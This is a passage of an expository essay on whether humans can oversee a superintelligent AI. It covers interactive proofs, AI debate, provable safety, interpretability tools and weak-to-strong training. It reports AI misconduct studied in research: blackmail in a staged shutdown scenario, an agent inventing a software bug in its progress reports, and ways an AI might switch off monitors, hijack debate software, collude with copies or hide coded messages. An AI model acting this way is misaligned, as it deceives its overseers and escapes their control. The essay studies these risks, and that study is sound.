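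They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the agent puts on each action in each situation, and a planner turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose that an AI could switch off the system that monitors it, and it leaves the system on. At least two kinds of agent would do this:

| Agent | Value of leaving it on | Value of switching it off | How the agent chooses | Choice |
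|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Leaves it on |
| Perversely incompetent, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Leaves it on |

The second agent wants the monitor off and reliably does the opposite of what it wants. The two agents will make the same choice in every other situation too, because the second agent's values are the reverse of the first's and it always picks the option it values least. A third agent might value nothing and follow a fixed list of responses that happens to match theirs.

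Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The problem is worse for humans, because a realistic account of a person's aims, biases and lapses would be much longer than one in which he wanted to do everything he did, even his mistakes. People avoid such conclusions by relying on shared ideas about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

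Both sides of the dispute over superintelligence already assume that the AI would be competent, which rules out the perverse agent. Watching a competent agent in enough different environments can greatly narrow its possible goals, but developers cannot safely include environments where it could actually take power.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that their observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, which no developer knows. Somebody who knew that about an AI would know whether it would ever seize power, and could ignore its goals. Their result is therefore a bigger problem for a sovereign AI, which has to learn what humans want, than for the idea of restraint. If an AI assumed nothing about how rational people are, then whatever it did, some human goal consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

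### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

The positive results begin with interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker checker tests the claim by asking the prover questions. The checker need not trust the prover or understand how it works.

The standard example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of the pairs. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Four points in a row and a central point with three neighbours both have three lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. With 50 points there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to relabel a graph, far too many to try one by one. Suppose that a prover claims two large graphs are different. The checker proceeds as follows:

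1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. She asks the prover which graph it came from.

If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance that a dishonest prover survives 20 rounds is

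(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. This holds however clever the prover is, because the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin for a cleverer mind to find. The prover might recognise graphs by means of concepts that no human could grasp, and the checker would still be entitled to believe the answer.

The method works for much more than graph problems. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that an efficient checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Incomprehensibility alone therefore doesn't establish premise 2 of the doubt, that nobody can check an incomprehensible mind for friendliness. A defender of the premise must also explain why friendliness is harder to check than the answers to these problems.

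An interactive proof supports the prover's claim but is not evidence of the prover's good character. A murderous AI could truthfully prove that two graphs are different. The proof also depends on the checker keeping her coin flips secret. A prover that had broken into her computer could read them and pass every round, even if its claim were false.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory to a person who questions a language model and sometimes carries out a check wrongly. They prove that the person can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. But each extra round gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person handles each round correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers well, the person is guaranteed only a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of accepting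 a true claim after 20 rounds.

Their guarantee also depends on how likely each check is to expose a false claim. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If there are 100 requirements and only one conflict, a random check misses it 99% of the time. The organiser would need 459 random checks, with repeats allowed, to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, so she would do better to check all 100. False claims about graphs are much easier to catch because each check exposes them half the time. An AI's plan with one catastrophic step among thousands of harmless ones is more like the schedule, unless someone can restate the plan so that a single flaw shows up in many places.

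### Debate

Whether a plan is acceptable depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue such questions in front of a human judge. Each AI gets a reward only if it wins, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too big for her. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If one debater, Alice, claims there are seven, she must say how many lie between 1 and 8 and how many between 9 and 16, and her two counts must add up to seven. The correct counts are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says four and three, her opponent, Bob, points to the second half. Alice must then divide that half, and Bob again picks a part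 where she is wrong. After four divisions she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3. The same method would settle a dispute about the primes up to a billion in about 30 divisions.

Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. A judge who looked at one AI's answer could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check. They present the result as an analogy, because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and human judges are not reliable algorithms.

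Debate may also help when an argument uses concepts the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs arguing about a proof thousands of pages long and narrowing their disagreement to whether one line follows from the lines before it. A judge who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still see that if there is only one forgetful functor, and each forgetful functor has only one "left adjoint", then there is only one left adjoint of a forgetful functor. This works when people can handle the concepts mechanically. Irving and colleagues admit that human reasoning often depends on concepts nobody can formalise, which make debates much harder to judge.

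Later work has dealt with some of the gaps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why competition between AIs matters. The main theorems about interactive proofs apply to mathematically precise tasks, and they fail if the task includes human verdicts that a computer can request but not calculate. With two competing AIs, a checker can verify long computations that depend on such verdicts, and she needs only a fixed number of verdicts however long the computation. For example, a lawyer might have to read only a few sentences of a huge contract. Honest debaters also no longer need unlimited computing power, but they must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge given enough time. This rules out reasoning that is incomprehensible in the sense of premise 1.

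*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may need to read very little of a debate. If a circuit of *s* simple logical steps can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 binary digits, or 23 for about a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This requires Bob to be able to find the wrong step, and the model assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

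Real debaters might not find the flaw in a dishonest argument. A dishonest AI could break an easy question into a thousand hard ones, so that its opponent knew the conclusion was false but could not say where the argument went wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true. Alice must then show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. This protects the judge from bad arguments but also defeats some good ones, because Alice can rely only on arguments that still hold when those probabilities change slightly. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers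 later found and corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she is lying about at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cited. Bob can check one of her cited papers at random and catch her at least a quarter of the time. After 16 tries, her chance of escaping is at most about 1%. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false citation could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues also prove that, for this kind of problem, no other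 rules could do substantially better if they can only consult human judgement, without using any knowledge of how it works.

A judge who reaches the right verdict can still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can select and frame true statements in ways that influence how the judge interprets the evidence. This is close to the manipulation that Carlsmith's alien restraints might not rule out.

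All these results describe which strategies win within the rules of the game, so they give little reassurance about an AI that can win by going outside them. Irving and colleagues mention that a strong enough debater might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. Two copies of an AI with the same alien goal might also prefer helping each other to exposing each other. The theorems also don't show that an AI that argues honestly in training will be honest when it has a real chance to take power.

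### Approving a successor

An interactive proof or a debate usually checks one answer at a time, but an AI that designed its own successor would have to approve a whole mind. It could not predict the successor's decisions in detail, a problem called Vingean uncertainty, so it would need a general reason to trust them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015).

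Suppose that the AI and its successor both reason in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. The successor takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. The AI would like to reason that whatever T proves is true, so that everything the successor does will be safe. But the AI also does its own reasoning in T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The AI then needs T to prove

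□φ → φ

for every statement φ it might have to rely on. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T can do basic arithmetic and proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So if T vouched for all its own proofs, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and that we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. This is the same as proving its own consistency, since the new axiom would cause a contradiction only if T proved φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. So the new axiom contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

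The AI could itself check the proof behind each of its successor's actions, but it would then have to anticipate those actions. Alternatively, the successor could reason in T while the AI reasons in a stronger system, T plus an axiom stating that T is reliable. Each generation would then have to use a weaker system than the one before, and if the first AI had 100 such axioms, none would be left after 100 generations. Researchers have looked for ways around this. One approach, logical induction, replaces proof with probabilities for mathematical statements, and an agent that uses it can come to trust its own later judgements in a limited sense.

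The theorem is a problem for an agent that insists on formal proof, but neither people nor language models make decisions that way. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic although it cannot prove its own consistency. Carlsmith's plan, in which each generation of AI helps humans build the next, could rely on evidence instead of proof, but errors would accumulate. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of producing an unsafe successor, the chance of at least one unsafe successor in 100 handovers would be about 63%.

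### Provably safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to design advanced AI so that its behavior can be mathematically proven. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the goal as systems that provably meet mathematically stated requirements, given a model of their environment. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls this approach the only path to controllable general AI. It proposes using AI to help automate the proofs, some of which would show that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a fixed limit. Even an untrusted AI could help, because a simple program can check each line of a formal proof that only a superintelligence could have found.

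*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the task into three parts. A safety specification states what must be true, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in that model. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest.

An AI might control the gates of a dam, with the specification that the water never rises above the wall. In the world model, at most 100 cubic metres of water flow in each second, and the open gates can release 120. A verifier could prove that the AI always opens the gates in time. If a storm then brings in 150 cubic metres a second, the proof is still valid, but the reservoir overflows. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes a safeguard in which the system monitors itself and moves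 to a safe state when events depart from its model. This helps only if the system detects the departure in time and has a safe state to move to.

A world model for a superintelligence would have to include people, and nobody can yet write down how people would respond to an AI that understood them better than they understood themselves. This supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that formal verification cannot work on such a scale. *On Controllability of AI* adds that even for ordinary software, researchers have struggled for years to test or measure safety precisely. Formal verification is much more promising for narrow jobs. An AI that only produced proofs for another program to check would need hardly any world model, as long as it had no other influence on the world.

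Both the proofs and the interactive checks require a formal statement of the claim being checked. "These two graphs are different" is easy to state formally, but "this AI will not harm people" has no agreed formal version. Harm is hard to define because a surgeon cuts people open to help them, and a vaccine that saves thousands of lives may kill someone. If the specification said only that no human heart may stop, an AI could satisfy it by keeping everyone unconscious on life support. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm, is less clear than it sounds, and many of his stories are about how his laws could go wrong.

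The impossibility results hold despite this vagueness, because Rice's theorem applies to any definition of harm that some programs meet and others do not. A guarantee of safety, however, needs one particular definition and is only as good as that definition. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why an AI cannot learn the definition just by watching people.

Debate uses a human judge instead of a formula, so human verdicts have to serve as the standard of correctness in its theorems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research of this kind assumes people's true preferences form a definite function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. That assumption may be reasonable for judging whether a program has a bug, but it is much less clearly so for judging whether an AI has manipulated someone, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation and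 an AI could change their minds while they were deciding.

Developers can state some restraints formally, such as never sending data outside a particular building or never blocking the signal from an off switch. A proof that an AI obeys these restraints would rule out several kinds of rogue action, including some that an alien mind might otherwise find attractive. But the AI could still persuade an engineer to carry a copy of it out of the building.

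## Experiments on translating machine concepts into human ones

Proofs and debates sometimes let people rely on an AI's answers without sharing its concepts, but they work best when someone can state the claim precisely. When no one can, a lot depends on how much of the machine's thinking people can put into their own terms. Researchers can now study this experimentally by looking inside a trained network for the distinctions it uses, then trying to name them or teach them to someone.

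### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to start, because machines have played it better than people for decades and new ideas are fairly easy to check. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack.

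They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something that helps to solve a task and has nothing irrelevant attached. A person who grasps the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to pick out birds. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each chess position. They worked in four steps:

1. They looked for directions that go with a plan, which is a series of moves made for some reason. They preferred directions that involve as few of the network's numbers as possible.
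2. They kept a direction only if it carried information present in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games but absent from its activity on human games.
3. They kept it only if they could teach it to another AI that did not already have it.
4. They turned the remaining directions into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions.

All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices. In one puzzle, most players would capture on the h5 square with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and admired plans like this.

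The study tested only four players, and if each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could have improved by learning what sort of move the program tends to choose, without understanding why. The grandmasters' comments count against this, although people can feel they have understood something when they haven't.

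The study is still good evidence that a machine can have ideas no human has had and that humans can learn them. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suspect that human players develop fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero never did. These ideas are superhuman in one sense, but they are not the incomprehensible concepts that premise 1 of the doubt requires.

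The study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can be shared this easily. The team discarded any concept that the other AI could not pick up, which may have removed the hardest ones, and the search could also miss concepts that do not correspond to a single direction. The players' skill matters too. Schut and colleagues wanted top grandmasters partly because such players might be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it. A beginner shown the queen move could memorise it and learn nothing else, and people overseeing a superintelligence might be more like the beginner than the grandmasters.

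### Why different minds might share concepts

The grandmasters' success would be less surprising if the world led different minds to learn the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but they affect distant objects almost entirely through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that in much of the physical world, what happens in one place affects things far away only through a small summary like this, and that a wide range of minds would find it efficient to learn the same summaries. If he is right, an AI would have its own reasons to use concepts like "temperature" and "tree".

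But the details worth keeping depend on what a mind can measure and do. An AI that could track and move single molecules might need distinctions that temperature leaves out. The hypothesis is also more convincing for trees than for honesty or manipulation, which depend on human practices. An AI that has to predict people would have reason to learn those concepts, though it might draw their boundaries differently.

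The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, makes a similar claim that researchers can test on neural networks. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. In a typical test, researchers give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. Each model turns every item into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The two maps have different axes, so researchers can't compare positions directly, but they can compare which items lie close together. With 1,000 picture-caption pairs, they might list each pair's ten nearest neighbours on both maps. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours per pair on average, so an average of three would be far more than chance would produce.

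Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can raise the usual similarity scores even if it doesn't make the models more alike. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that a picture of a horse might go with the caption of a bridge, and measured how much agreement remained. That agreement can't come from what the items have in common. After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the maps largely disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were neighbours, even between pictures and text, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. For example, two models might both put horses beside donkeys and lorries beside vans, but disagree about whether animals in general are closer to vehicles or to plants. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim of convergence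 the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The finding depends partly on how strict the comparison is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and finds that under a lenient standard, agreement generally grows with the size of the vision model, both among neighbours and in the overall structure. Under stricter standards, both kinds of agreement weaken, and significant agreement is rarer in the overall structure than among neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such differences by ranking the standards from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, which is close to the weakest. The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that models agree on which things are similar, which is much weaker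 than the claim that they share a picture of reality.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that people could understand what the models agreed on. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained systems could arrive at the same distinction without it matching any human concept. They also mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If that is right, agreement would be more informative, and researchers looking for alien concepts should start with features peculiar to one model. Language models also learn from much the same human writing, so their agreement may reflect the writing as much as the world. Learning from human writing is a reason to expect them to share many human concepts, but this applies less to systems that learn mostly by other means, as AlphaZero did.

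### Putting internal activity into words

A language model can describe its reasoning in writing, but that writing is less reliable for monitoring than it once was, so researchers also try to translate the model's internal activity. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild that activity from a few components at a time, called features, chosen from a long list. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what the feature represents.

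The method doesn't need a human concept as a starting point, but somebody still has to supply one to label the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of such tools is still complex and has to be interpreted. A label can also correctly describe when a feature appears but be misleading about what the feature does. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which some features tracked recognisable properties of the text but had little effect on the model's computation.

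#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary prose. They point out that sparse autoencoders can leave unpredictable gaps, and that a weighted sum of items from a fixed list can express only so much. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training improves both copies according to how accurate the reconstruction is, which the researchers measure as

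fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean).

If the descriptions were useless, the second copy could do no better than guess the average every time, which would score 0. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The system scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial practice on summaries of text, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training. A few short paragraphs of English can therefore preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the model's activity at one point.

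The score doesn't show how important the lost part is. It could be noise, or it could include a small signal that determines whether the model obeys an instruction. The score also doesn't measure human understanding, because another copy of the model rebuilds the numbers. The main training objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from the original style of writing. In principle, the two copies could still come to use an innocent phrase as a code that a human reader would miss.

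The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

To test whether a description of a model's internal activity captures something the model uses, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed the activity from each version, and added the difference to the model's actual activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse"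 or "house".

The method has also helped to explain a real fault that had puzzled researchers. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language. Though incomplete, they led the researchers to the cause, faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

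#### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study the part of a model's activity that is ready to be put into words. For each word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in the activity would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts, which gives each word its own direction in the activity. They use the name J-space for the part of the activity that can be made by combining a small number of these directions. The name comes from the Jacobian, the mathematical object that records such effects.

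In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model's J-space contained "nine" partway through the network and "seven" further on, but its output included neither word.

Only about 25 of the word directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. But they strongly influence what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another before it answered. They split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space, which was typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap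 of the outside part did so in 5%.

Anthropic explains that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When Gurnee and colleagues heavily suppressed it, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions that required several steps of silent reasoning fell almost to zero.

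The features outside the J-space consist largely of grammar and other bookkeeping, and people can understand much of this even if the model cannot report it. Similarly, most English speakers put adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule, but linguists can state it fairly well. The results therefore don't show that at least 90% of the model's activity is alien.

The researchers cannot make sense of some of what appears in the J-space. They suggest that these readings may be noise, real content that they fail to recognise, or concepts that no single word names. For example, "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, shows up only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". They also do not consider the J-space sufficient for monitoring an AI, partly because a well-practised bad habit might bypass it.

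One of their experiments bears directly on restraint. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. This also improved its conduct in uninterrupted tasks, which they had not trained. In a test where an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, the dishonesty score for the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on representations that people can recognise. In a second test of honesty, removing such directions reversed only part of the gain, and the researchers could not establish what caused the rest.

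### Concepts with no human counterpart

Tools that report in English are badly suited to finding concepts for which English has no words. Pierucci and colleagues propose a new field, xeno-interpretability, to look for them. They define M as all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The remainder is

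X = M \ H,

and its members are "xeno-representations". The ideas behind AlphaZero's puzzles would not count, because the grandmasters learned them.

It matters whether "adequately" refers to the concepts people have now or to any they could acquire. Pierucci and colleagues write of distinctions unavailable to human cognition, but they also hope that people will eventually understand some xeno-representations. If the word refers to any concepts people could acquire, X would shrink as people learned, and only what remained after all possible learning would support premise 1.

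#### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a model has far more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. Let Z be the set of all internal states that the model could be in. Any way of dividing Z into states that have a property and states that lack it picks out a subset of Z, so there are as many properties as subsets. The argument then runs as follows:

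1. Every description that people can write down is a finite string of symbols. Somebody could arrange all such strings in an endless numbered list, with the shortest first.
2. If Z is infinite, then by a theorem of Georg Cantor it has too many subsets to fit in any numbered list.
3. Some properties of the model's states therefore have no finite description at all.

A real computer has a finite number of states, so all its properties can have finite descriptions, but most of those descriptions would be too long to be usable. A system of ten on/off units has 2^10 = 1,024 states and so 2^1024 possible properties, or about 1.8 × 10^308. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 5 × 10^147 descriptions up to 100 characters long, so nearly all of the system's properties have no description that short.

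The argument is valid, but it shows only that distinctions without names are possible. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary, like sets of states chosen by coin toss. The same numbers apply to a panel of ten light bulbs, which nobody thinks has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it is a stable part of the model's own computation.

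The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to real models. A model's weights and program compute every distinction it uses, which makes them a finite description of each one. That description may be billions of numbers that nobody can understand, so people need to know whether there is a shorter one they can follow. Counting subsets doesn't help with that, and Yampolskiy's argument from data compression has the same weakness.

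#### Looking where the light is

Pierucci and colleagues also compare interpretability research to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. Neural networks can represent things in an enormous number of ways, but researchers keep finding concepts that people already have. This may be because researchers usually judge a method's results by whether somebody can give them a readable label, even when the method does not start from a human concept.

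This criticism applies to much of the evidence above. The J-space method can display only words from the model's vocabulary, a natural language autoencoder can write only text, and Schut and colleagues discarded concepts they could not teach. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence about what fraction of a model's concepts are human ones. But the criticism does not show that models have alien concepts, because these methods would yield only human concepts whether or not the models had others.

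Training on human writing also makes a large overlap between machine and human concepts likely. Pierucci and colleagues agree but add that training may also produce intermediate steps that help with prediction and match nothing in human thought.

They expect the overlap to shrink if developers train AIs to cooperate with one another. They cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, whose agents began with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a shared task. In other experiments, agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. How alien an AI's concepts become may therefore depend on developers' choices, such as whether they keep rewarding messages that people can read. Even a message in good English, though, could affect the receiving AI in ways a human reader would not expect.

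#### Three tests for a candidate

A search for alien concepts cannot begin by saying what they mean. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for internal structures that pass three tests:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Altering it changes the model's later computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of what it represents, while the structure itself remains stable.

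Researchers should compare each alteration to a model with a random one of the same size, because any strong disturbance is likely to change what the model does. They should also confirm the effect on new data, since a search through thousands of patterns will turn up a few that look striking by chance.

They imagine a feature that activates for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" describes all four fairly well. But the feature might respond to something more exact, which includes some violated expectations and excludes others for reasons nobody can state.

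The example also shows how hard it is to know when the third test has been met. Researchers who cannot name a feature may only need a better tool or more time. A machine that tracked entropy in 1800 could have passed all three tests, because physicists did not develop the concept until later in the century. Passing the tests would show that people lack a concept now, not that they could never acquire it.

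Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations, and some of these are not very alien. An "echoid", for instance, would make distant words more likely to share a particular letter, a pattern anyone could understand once somebody had noticed it. The unreadable parts of the J-space might include real candidates, but Gurnee and colleagues have not studied them systematically, and they could be noise. The experiments so far show that human and machine concepts overlap substantially, but nobody has measured the remainder. If it is small, it would be the kind of partial failure of translation that Davidson thought people could make sense of.

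### Acting on a pattern nobody can name

People might be able to use such a pattern for safety without ever learning what it means. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to detect, monitor and constrain the structures that govern an AI's behaviour before anyone can interpret those structures.

Suppose that an unnamed pattern precedes 90% of a model's attempts to switch off its monitor and appears in only 1 in 1,000 of its other tasks. Developers could set an alarm that pauses the model whenever the pattern appears. If the model made 100 such attempts in a million tasks, the alarm would catch about 90 of them. It would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 12 would be genuine. Developers might well accept that many false alarms to prevent most of the attempts.

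Developers can work out these rates only from attempts they have already seen. If they knew that the pattern meant "nobody is checking this", they could predict that it would appear when the AI had a real chance to take power, and they could ask what else it affected.

Studying unnamed patterns could also expose gaps in safety tests. Developers test for dangers they can describe, such as deception and power-seeking. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that an AI's actions might instead depend on a distinction that matches no human idea, one that combines how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how near the task is to completion. Such a distinction need not be a goal, but if an AI's restraint depended on it, the AI could behave well in a long series of tests and then badly in a situation that looked the same to its developers. Researchers who had located the pattern could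 vary it directly in a safe test and see whether the AI still showed restraint. If it didn't, they would know that the restraint could fail, but not which real situations would make it fail.

Altering a pattern permanently is riskier. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of the runs it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, that figure fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

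The researchers could draw that conclusion because the directions were labeled. If the pattern had been unlabeled, they would have known only that removing it made blackmail more likely. They might reasonably have taken it for a restraint and strengthened it, which could have made the model more inclined to treat real events as fiction.

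## Experiments on how trained restraint generalises

Developers can reward restraint only where a person or another AI can tell whether a model has shown it. A superintelligence would also face choices that no human could assess, and its restraint would have to carry over to them. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can run smaller experiments in which the overseer is less capable than the model. They can also study what else a model learns when they train it on a narrow task.

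### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human overseer. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a weak model on the correct answers to a task and then had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
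3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then measured

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (perfectly taught student − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 90% if taught perfectly. If the student gets 75% right after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap, and if it merely copies the teacher, it has recovered none. The hope is that the strong model already knows how to do the task from pretraining and the teacher only has to convey which task it is, just as a father who spells badly can still tell a well-read daughter that he wants the words spelled correctly.

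On 22 sets of language tasks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% with teachers closer to their own level. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because developers use predictions of human preferences to train assistants.

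Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks when they also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student disagrees because it knows better, but it could also make a student that has learned schmonesty, where its teacher meant honesty, more confident in schmonesty.

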